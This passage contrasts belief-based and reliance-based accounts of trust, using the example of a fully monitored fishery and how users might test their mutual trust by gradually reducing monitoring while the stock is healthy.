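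The accounts also differ on a fishery where satellites and cameras show every boat's conduct to everyone. On the belief account, trust could hardly be higher, since everyone expects everyone else to comply, but on the reliance account the users may have no trust at all, because they have never had to rely on one another without checking. The difference would matter if the equipment broke down, because the users' confidence would rest on records made under full observation, when even an opportunist had reason to comply. They could test whether they can manage with less monitoring by reducing it gradually while the stock is healthy enough to survive a breach.
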